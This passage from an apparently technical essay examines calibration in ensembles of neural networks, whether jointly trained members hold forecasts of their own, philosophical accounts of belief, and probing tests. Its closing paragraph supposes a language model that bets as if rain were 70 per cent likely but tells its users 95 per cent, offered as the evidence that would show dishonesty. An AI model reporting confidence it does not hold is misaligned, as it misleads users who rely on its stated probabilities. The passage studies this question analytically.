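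The average was even less well calibrated when the predictors were very different. Wu and Gales calibrated four ensembles, each made of a different kind of network, and averaged them with equal weights. The average had a calibration error of 12.2 points, which scaling cut to 2.2. Without the much weaker LeNets, the error was 1.9 points before scaling and 1.2 after.

Wu and Gales chose temperatures that minimised calibration error, which is not a proper score. As a result, scaling after averaging lowered the DenseNet-100 ensemble's calibration error but raised its log loss from 0.670 to 0.685. Fitting the temperature to the log loss, as Rahaman and Thiery recommend, is safer.

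### Tuning members for the ensemble

Designers usually choose training settings that suit one network, then use them for every member. In *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles*, from November 2025, Fredsgaard and Schmidt tested whether choosing settings that suit the whole ensemble works better. The members still train independently, and only the choice of settings depends on the aggregate forecast.

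They used four tasks: classifying photographs (CIFAR-10), chemical compounds (NCI1), types of forest cover (Covertype) and news articles (AG News). The ensembles had four members for the first two tasks and eight for the others. They applied temperature scaling in two ways, giving each member its own best temperature or giving all members the one temperature that minimised the ensemble's log loss. The table shows calibration errors in percentage points when 5 per cent of the training data was set aside to choose the temperatures.

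| Task | Members: unscaled | Members: own temperatures | Members: shared temperature | Ensemble: unscaled | Ensemble: own temperatures | Ensemble: shared temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.7 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| Compounds | 3.9 | 5.0 | 4.6 | 2.8 | 4.8 | 3.9 |
| Forest cover | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| News | 3.8 | 1.6 | 3.5 | 2.1 | 4.2 | 2.1 |

On the news articles, correcting each member more than halved the members' calibration error but doubled the ensemble's. On the photographs, it also reduced the members' error and increased the ensemble's, but by less. On the chemical compounds, both kinds of scaling did harm, probably because there were only about 160 examples for choosing the temperatures. These effects are modest, since the shared temperature changed the ensemble's log loss by no more than 0.003 on any task.

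The shared temperature acts on the members before averaging, so it changes their forecasts as well as the average. Fredsgaard and Schmidt also tried scaling the average instead, and the ensemble's log loss and calibration were almost the same either way. This suggests that the members' extra miscalibration on the photographs was unnecessary, though the comparison used only one random seed per task.

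Weight decay takes more computation to tune, because every candidate setting requires training a whole ensemble. The ensemble's best setting was weaker than a single network's on three tasks and the same on the news articles. The table shows how the results changed when the ensemble used its own best setting instead of the single network's.

| Task | Ensemble's error rate | Ensemble's log loss | Ensemble's calibration error | Members' calibration error |
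|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 4.09% to 4.12% | 0.129 to 0.127 | 0.9 to 0.6 | 1.2 to 1.3 |
| Compounds | 19.22% to 18.47% | 0.443 to 0.435 | 3.4 to 3.4 | 4.2 to 5.1 |
| Forest cover | 3.31% to 3.16% | 0.084 to 0.083 | 0.1 to 0.4 | 0.3 to 0.6 |

On all three tasks, the ensemble's log loss fell slightly and the members' calibration became slightly worse. Weaker weight decay lets each member overfit a little more, but averaging cancels some of the resulting errors.

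Early stopping gave the most consistent benefit. The usual method stops training a member when its own loss on held-out data stops improving. Fredsgaard and Schmidt instead continued training all the members until the ensemble's loss stopped improving. This took longer and gave the ensemble a lower error rate and log loss on every task. The members also became more accurate, but their calibration and log loss generally got worse. Applying temperature scaling afterwards did not consistently improve the results further.

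All of this requires labelled examples that no member has trained on, and setting aside too many raises the error rate. On the photographs, the unscaled ensemble's error rate was 4.08 per cent with 1 per cent of the data set aside and 4.65 per cent with 20 per cent. One compromise is to give each member a different held-out set that partly overlaps with those of two other members. Each example then helps to train some members, and pairs of members can still be tested together. With 20 per cent held out this way, the error rate was 4.51 per cent.

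### Overconfident members or a later correction

An average of honest forecasts needs more confidence, which can come from the members or from a correction after averaging. In the two-signal example, if each forecaster reports 94 per cent instead of 80, and 6 instead of 20, the plain average gives the correct probability in every case. If they report honestly, applying a temperature of ½ to the average gives exactly the same forecasts.

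| Method | Each member's squared loss | Aggregate's squared loss |
|---|---|---|
| Honest members, plain average | 0.160 | 0.131 |
| Overconfident members, plain average | 0.180 | 0.118 |
| Honest members, average corrected afterwards | 0.160 | 0.118 |

Overconfidence also raises the spread from 0.029 to 0.062, although the forecasters have learned nothing new. A training scheme that made members exaggerate in this way would appear to have created useful diversity, and it would improve the aggregate forecast. But fitting one number to held-out data would also improve the average of independently trained members. The same applies to strategic exaggeration in forecasting contests. A fair test of shared credit should therefore recalibrate both ensembles before comparing their probabilities, as Mehrtens and colleagues did with their diversity regularisers.

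Correcting the average is the better default when suitable labelled data are available. It takes little computation, and temperature scaling never changes the ensemble's chosen label. It can also work where making the members overconfident can't. Suppose one forecaster's signal is right 90 per cent of the time and the other's 60 per cent. When both signals indicate the event, its probability is 93 per cent. When only the better signal does, it is 86 per cent. For a plain average to give the right probability in every case, the better forecaster's report would have to differ by about 158 percentage points between a positive and a negative signal, which is impossible. Honest reports average 75 and 65 per cent in the two cases above, and a fitted curve can raise them to 93 and 86.

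But a correction that uses only the average must treat all cases with the same average alike. Suppose again that half the time one forecaster copies the other, and that the input shows when this happens. When both report 80 per cent, the correct forecast is 80 if the report was copied and 94 if the reports were independent. A single curve applied to the average gives 86 in both cases. Members that had learned to exaggerate only in the independent cases would get both right, as would a correction that also used the input. Shared credit therefore has an advantage over temperature scaling here, provided that the members learn where to exaggerate.

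Leaving overconfident members alone can be reasonable if there are no labelled data to spare and nobody will use the members separately. Averaging alone brought the DenseNet-121 ensemble's calibration error down to 1.6 points, and neither kind of scaling in the table improved on that. But the members' overconfidence may not match the amount by which averaging lowers confidence, as the LeNets show. Overconfidence also doesn't help when it is in the wrong labels, as with winner-takes-all specialists.

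### Who needs calibrated members

Miscalibrated members do no harm to someone who reads only the aggregate forecast, but they may badly mislead someone who consults a single member. In the two-signal example, an overconfident forecaster reports 94 per cent and is wrong one time in five, when a reader would expect about one in 17.

Removing a member causes a similar problem. If one of the two overconfident forecasters is removed, the other still reports 94 per cent when 80 is correct. A correction fitted to a pair of calibrated forecasters also becomes wrong, because it would turn the remaining forecaster's correct 80 into 94. But the user can remove that correction to recover the correct forecast. In a larger ensemble, the user can fit a new temperature without retraining any members.

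People also use disagreement between members as a warning that a prediction is uncertain. Suppose a hospital sends a case to a doctor whenever two models differ by more than 70 percentage points. When the models receive conflicting signals, their forecasts differ by 60 points if they are calibrated, which triggers no referral, but by 88 points if they are overconfident, which does. The hospital could choose a new threshold, but it would first have to know that the models are overconfident.

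The members' miscalibration may be slight, as in Fredsgaard and Schmidt's photograph task, or severe, as in Özdogan and colleagues' word-recognition task.

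## Whether a member of a jointly trained ensemble has forecasts of its own

Calling a member miscalibrated assumes that its output is a forecast. That is reasonable if the member was trained on its own loss. If the loss was computed only on the ensemble's average, the member's output may be just one part of a forecast, with no meaning as a probability by itself.

### Why the joint loss leaves the members' outputs open

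Suppose two members each give rain a probability of 60 per cent. If one moves to 100 and the other to 20, the average is still 60. A loss that depends only on the average is the same for both pairs of forecasts, whether or not it rains and whatever the scoring rule.

The same holds for any number of members. Let p_i(x) be member i's probability for input x, and add an offset d_i(x) to each one. If the offsets sum to zero for every input, the average stays the same, and so the loss stays the same on every example, including those not used in training. For each input, the joint loss of M members constrains only their average probability, which leaves M − 1 degrees of freedom.

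If two members' probabilities average 60 per cent, each can be anywhere from 20 to 100 per cent, because a probability can't exceed 100. Averaging logits instead allows a wider range. For example, probabilities of about 92 and 17 per cent also combine to give 60.

Lin and colleagues attribute the difficulty of joint training to this freedom. In the extreme arrangements they study, every member puts all its probability on a single answer. If six members give rain a probability of 100 per cent and four give it 0, the ensemble forecasts a 60 per cent chance of rain, although no member's output is close to 60.

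As Webb and colleagues put it, jointly trained networks "cannot directly target their own losses".

### What ties an output down

In principle, any weight on the members' own losses removes their freedom to output different probabilities that have the same average. Suppose that every member could learn the true probability q for each input, and that the members' average loss counts for 1 per cent of the objective (β = 0.99). If every member outputs q, both parts of the objective are at their minimum. Any other set of outputs with the same average has the same aggregate loss but a higher average loss for the members. The best solution is therefore unique for every β below 1, although the penalty for departing from it is small when β is close to 1.

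Lin and colleagues trained ensembles of 32 logistic regressions from three kinds of starting point. A weight of 1 per cent was enough to bring the three losses on new data within 0.0005 of each other. With the joint loss alone, they ranged from 0.384 to 0.413.

If the members have different information, the blended loss can still determine their outputs, but those outputs are not their honest forecasts. In the example where two members each observe one factor, setting λ = 0.5 made each member report 1.33 times its factor.

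Separate inputs also reduce members' freedom to add offsets that cancel. If all members see the same input, their offsets can vary with it and still cancel. But if each member sees its own independent part of the input, one member's offset can't depend on what another sees, so only constant offsets always cancel. In the two-factor example, joint training makes each member output twice its factor plus a constant. Anyone who knows the constant can recover the honest forecast by subtracting it and halving the result.

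Limited capacity can also determine a member's output. In Lin and colleagues' artificial problem, each input is a point in a square. The outcome is always 1 in the lower right quarter, always 0 in the upper left quarter and a coin flip in the other two. To match these probabilities, half of the members must be almost certain of a 1 everywhere in the right half, and the other half of the members almost certain of a 1 everywhere in the lower half. In the upper right quarter, the first group gives a 1 a probability of nearly 100 per cent and the second group nearly 0, which average to 50.

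Each group's output is now fixed, although which members belong to which group is not. Yet both groups make near-certain predictions about coin flips. When a member of the first group assigns a probability close to 1 to the outcome 1, that outcome occurs only 75 per cent of the time. Training can therefore fix a member's output completely without making it a calibrated forecast.

Different combinations of member outputs can give the same joint loss, and the random initialisation determines which one training reaches. In the earlier regression example, joint training moved predictions of 3 and 7 to 4 and 8, but a different start could have ended with 8 and 4. Part of each member's output therefore comes from the random start and carries no information about the input.

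A good starting point may help members keep usable forecasts when an ensemble averages their probabilities. Lin and colleagues prove that a member giving the correct answer a probability of κ has a responsibility of at least κ/M, where M is the number of members. With eight members and κ = 0.4, that minimum is 5 per cent.

### Three candidates for a member's forecast

There is also a good case that a jointly trained member does have forecasts. It is a function from inputs to probabilities, and anyone can run it alone and compare its outputs with what happens. Those outputs may contain a lot of information, though on the wrong scale.

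At least three things could count as the member's forecast: its raw output, its output after a correction fitted to held-out data, and the best prediction a simple model can make from the numbers in the network's last layer before the output.

Suppose members A and B forecast rain and were trained only on the loss of their averaged forecast. Mornings come in four equally common types. A's internal state distinguishes all four, but its output takes only two values.

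| Type of morning | How often it rains | A's output | B's output | Average of A and B | A recalibrated | Read from A's internal state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 95% | 85% | 90% | 70% | 90% |
| 2 | 50% | 95% | 5% | 50% | 70% | 50% |
| 3 | 30% | 5% | 55% | 30% | 20% | 30% |
| 4 | 10% | 5% | 15% | 10% | 20% | 10% |
| Squared loss | | 0.228 | 0.228 | 0.160 | 0.185 | 0.160 |

The average is exactly right on every type of morning. A's raw output is barely better than forecasting the overall rate of 45 per cent every day, which has a loss of 0.248. But it rains on 70 per cent of mornings when A outputs 95 per cent, and on 20 per cent when A outputs 5 per cent. Recalibration replaces A's outputs with these frequencies. A model trained on A's internal state does better still, because it can distinguish type 1 mornings from type 2.

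Either the recalibrated output or the internal reading could count as A's honest forecast. The choice depends on whether A can be said to have learned a distinction that never affects its output.

The recalibrated forecast also depends on how flexible the correction is. B gives a different output for each type of morning, so a lookup table can identify the type from the output and return the true chance of rain. But B outputs 5 per cent on type 2 mornings, when the chance of rain is 50 per cent, and 55 per cent when the chance is 30 per cent. Temperature scaling can't fix this because it keeps forecasts in the same order, and the best order-preserving correction has a loss of 0.180.

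Reading A's internal state with a second model raises a similar problem. If the state still carries most of the input, a powerful enough one could learn to compute the chance of rain from it, and A would get credit for what that model learned. Keeping the second model simple helps, as does running the same test on an untrained copy of A.

The outputs of members trained under some other schemes need more careful interpretation. A winner-takes-all member's output is a forecast of the outcome given that the member wins. In a mixture of experts, training may never have constrained an expert's output on inputs that the gate sends to other experts.

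### What dishonesty would require

A's raw output is not its honest forecast in the technical sense, because it isn't the best report A could make alone. In the ordinary sense, A is dishonest only if it believes something different from what it reports. Deception requires more, because it means knowingly misleading someone (Smolin and Wilder, 2026, *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*).

The better-informed player in the prize game had such a belief. She thought rain had a 60 per cent chance but reported 100 because it paid better, and she would presumably have used 60 per cent to decide whether to carry an umbrella. To say the same of A, one would have to show that 70 per cent is its belief and not just a frequency that a statistician worked out from its record.

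Offering A a proper score would not settle whether it has forecasts of its own. Herrmann and Levinstein point out in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) that researchers can promise a language model money for accurate forecasts, but the model can't receive it and may not care about it. A rain classifier can't understand the offer. Retraining A on its own loss would change its output, but it could also change what A has learned, in which case the new output would be evidence about a different member.

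### Belief as the best explanation of behaviour

On some accounts of belief, a system's internal workings are of secondary importance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the example of Rudolfo, an alien who becomes a tax lawyer and football fan. It seems natural to say he has beliefs about tax deadlines and field goals, even if we know nothing about what is in his head. Interpretationists hold that a system has certain beliefs and desires if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it has them and is rational.

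A standard objection to the simplest accounts of this kind is that behaviour depends on desires as well as beliefs. Someone who believes it will rain takes an umbrella only if she wants to stay dry. Similarly, A's output of 95 per cent fits two descriptions equally well. One is of a forecaster who believes the probability is 95 per cent and wants a good score of her own. The other is of a forecaster who believes it is 70, knows that B averages 45 on such mornings and wants the average of the two outputs to be right, since (95 + 45)/2 = 70. The second description also predicts A's output of 5 per cent if she believes the probability is 20 and B averages 35.

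If B were removed, a rational forecaster that fit the second description would switch from 95 to 70. A would still output 95, which counts against that description. This provides little support for the first description, because A produces only one kind of output and would produce the same one in any circumstances.

In a richer test, Smolin and Wilder gave language models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening for kidney disease, the hidden-role game Werewolf and the results of social science experiments. For each case, they asked for 16 responses, including a numerical probability and 13 yes-or-no decisions. Some decisions were bets, and others came with a stated penalty for each kind of mistake. They used some of the responses to infer a single number to represent the model's degree of belief, then used that number to predict the rest.

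For the most capable models, the predictions ranked the cases correctly about 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The stated probability alone accounted for over 90 per cent of the predictive performance for the best models. Weaker models were less predictable, and their decisions also depended on the wording, since they often needed more confidence to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision described differently. Smolin and Wilder suggest that even the weaker models can have degrees of belief, though not necessarily in the form of probabilities.

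This gives some support to the recalibrated candidate, since a report can reflect a belief without having the right numerical scale. But the test provides no evidence about A, because it depends on one number predicting many different responses, and A has only one response to each morning.

The test would be informative for Lin and colleagues' ensembles, whose members are language models. A researcher could ask each member to place bets and make decisions as well as answer questions. If a single inferred probability predicted all of these and differed consistently from the probability the member stated, there would be some reason to think the member had a belief distinct from its report. I expect the members that gave the same answer letter to every HellaSwag question would do badly on this test.

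It is also hard to decide whose belief a forecast expresses. Smolin and Wilder had two models write several separate passages of reasoning about the same case, then sampled several probabilities after each passage. About half of the variation in the probabilities came from which passage the model was continuing, so they conclude that it can be useful to distinguish the beliefs of one run from those of the underlying model. In an ensemble, the belief could similarly belong to a member or to the whole. If behaviour is the test, A and B together are a better candidate than either alone, because their average matches the chance of rain every time.

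### Belief as an internal state that tracks the truth

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, representationalists hold that believing something requires an internal representation of it that plays the right role in reasoning and action. One of them, Fred Dretske, explains representation by function. Some marine bacteria contain tiny magnets that line up with the Earth's field and guide them down to water with little oxygen, which is safer for them. In Dretske's view, the magnets represent the direction of this water because their function is to indicate it. He doesn't credit the bacteria with beliefs, because he thinks beliefs require many such systems working together and some ability to learn.

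If training determines the function of a network's output, the function of A's output is to supply whatever B's output lacks. A's output of 95 per cent would then not misrepresent the chance of rain, because its function is not to indicate that chance.

However, Herrmann and Levinstein warn against inferring what a system represents from the goal of its training. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, yet humans track the truth about many things because doing so helps them reproduce. A's internal state could likewise track rain because doing so helps A correct the average.

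They propose four standards for deciding whether an internal state is like a belief, each of which a system can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- accuracy: what we read from the state is mostly right on questions where the system should know the answer;
- coherence: the readings roughly obey the laws of probability and do not change when we rephrase a question;
- uniformity: the same way of reading the state works across different subjects;
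- use: the system relies on the state, in the way it would rely on a belief, to produce its output.

The detailed reading of A's internal state passes the test for accuracy, with a loss of 0.160, but fails the test for use. A outputs 95 per cent on both type 1 and type 2 mornings, so changing its state from one type to the other would not change the forecast.

The coarser distinction, between the first two types of morning and the last two, does affect A's output. If an experimenter switched A from its state for wetter mornings to its state for drier ones on a type 1 morning, A's output would drop to 5 per cent and the average would fall from 90 to 45. By the standard of use, the state behind the recalibrated forecast is therefore more like a belief than the more accurate reading is. But nothing in A need represent the number 70, because the figures of 70 and 20 per cent come from the held-out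 record.

The other two standards hardly apply to A, which covers a single subject and never forecasts combinations such as rain with wind. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, add that nearly every theory of belief requires some disposition to act. They find strong evidence that large language models represent the world, but inconclusive evidence that they have such dispositions. The case that a rain classifier has beliefs is much weaker.

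### One term of a sum

On a type 2 morning, A's 95 and B's 5 are terms in a calculation whose answer is 50. Neither is an estimate of that answer, just as the 3 in 10 − 3 = 7 is not an estimate of 7. Calling B miscalibrated then means only that its output would do badly if someone used it as a probability. I think this reply is right for classifiers that trained only on the joint loss and that nobody consults separately.

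It becomes less convincing once the members' own losses have some weight. Training then penalises each member for errors in its own output, so it is fair to call that output a forecast and its miscalibration a defect. But like a thermometer that reads two degrees too high, a miscalibrated member is inaccurate rather than dishonest.

A company that showed customers A's output as "95 per cent chance of rain" would still mislead them, and the company would be at fault. A language model is a harder case because it can write that it is 95 per cent sure. That sentence gets its meaning from English, not from the joint loss, so the comparison with a term in a sum no longer works.

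### Tests of a single member

The simplest test is to score the member alone and compare its score with those of an independently trained network and a constant forecast of the overall rate. A good score shows that the member's raw output is usable as a forecast, but a bad one could mean either that the output contains little information about the outcome or that it is on the wrong scale. In Webb and colleagues' ensemble of 64 small networks, the members' average loss rose sharply as training approached the fully joint setting.

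Every member needs its own score, because members of the same ensemble can differ greatly. In one of Webb and colleagues' jointly trained ensembles, only one of ten networks developed strong filters in its first layer, which suggests that the others had learned little. The dominant network in such an ensemble may have good forecasts of its own.

Removing a member shows how much the ensemble depends on it, but not why. If A leaves, the loss rises from 0.160 to 0.228. Removing a member that output 20 per cent every day could also raise the loss, even though its output contained no information about the weather, because its partner would have learned to compensate for it. To tell whether the ensemble has lost information or only an offset, one can fit a new correction to the remaining members. If this restores the original loss, no information was lost. A lookup table for B does restore the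 loss to 0.160, so B's output already contained all of A's information about rain.

Recalibration should use one held-out set to fit the correction and another to score it. If subtracting a constant (as in Jeffares and colleagues' test for offsets) or applying a single temperature is enough, the member had a forecast on the wrong scale. If only a lookup table works, its outputs are closer to a code than a forecast. If a correction fitted to coastal data fails on inland data, the output has no stable meaning as a probability, even if it looked well calibrated on the coastal data.

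Probing means training a small model, or probe, to read information from another model's internal state. It can be very effective. Goldstein and Levinstein describe a language model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Probes could classify each square as black, white or empty from the model's internal state, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent.

Probes can also detect a different feature from the one intended. Herrmann and Levinstein had earlier tested probes that seemed to detect whether a language model represented a statement as true. The probes were over 80 per cent accurate on a set of common facts, but only 40 to 60 per cent accurate once the set included negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". They had evidently picked up something that coincided with truth in the original sentences.

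A successful probe therefore needs a follow-up in which the experimenter changes the internal state and checks whether the output changes as expected. If it doesn't, the information is available to the experimenter but the member does not use it. If it does, and the state corresponds to a different probability from the one the member outputs, the member has something like a belief that differs from its report. Establishing dishonesty would also require evidence that the difference depended on the audience, as it would if a language model bet as though the chance of rain were 70 per cent but told its users it was 95 per cent.
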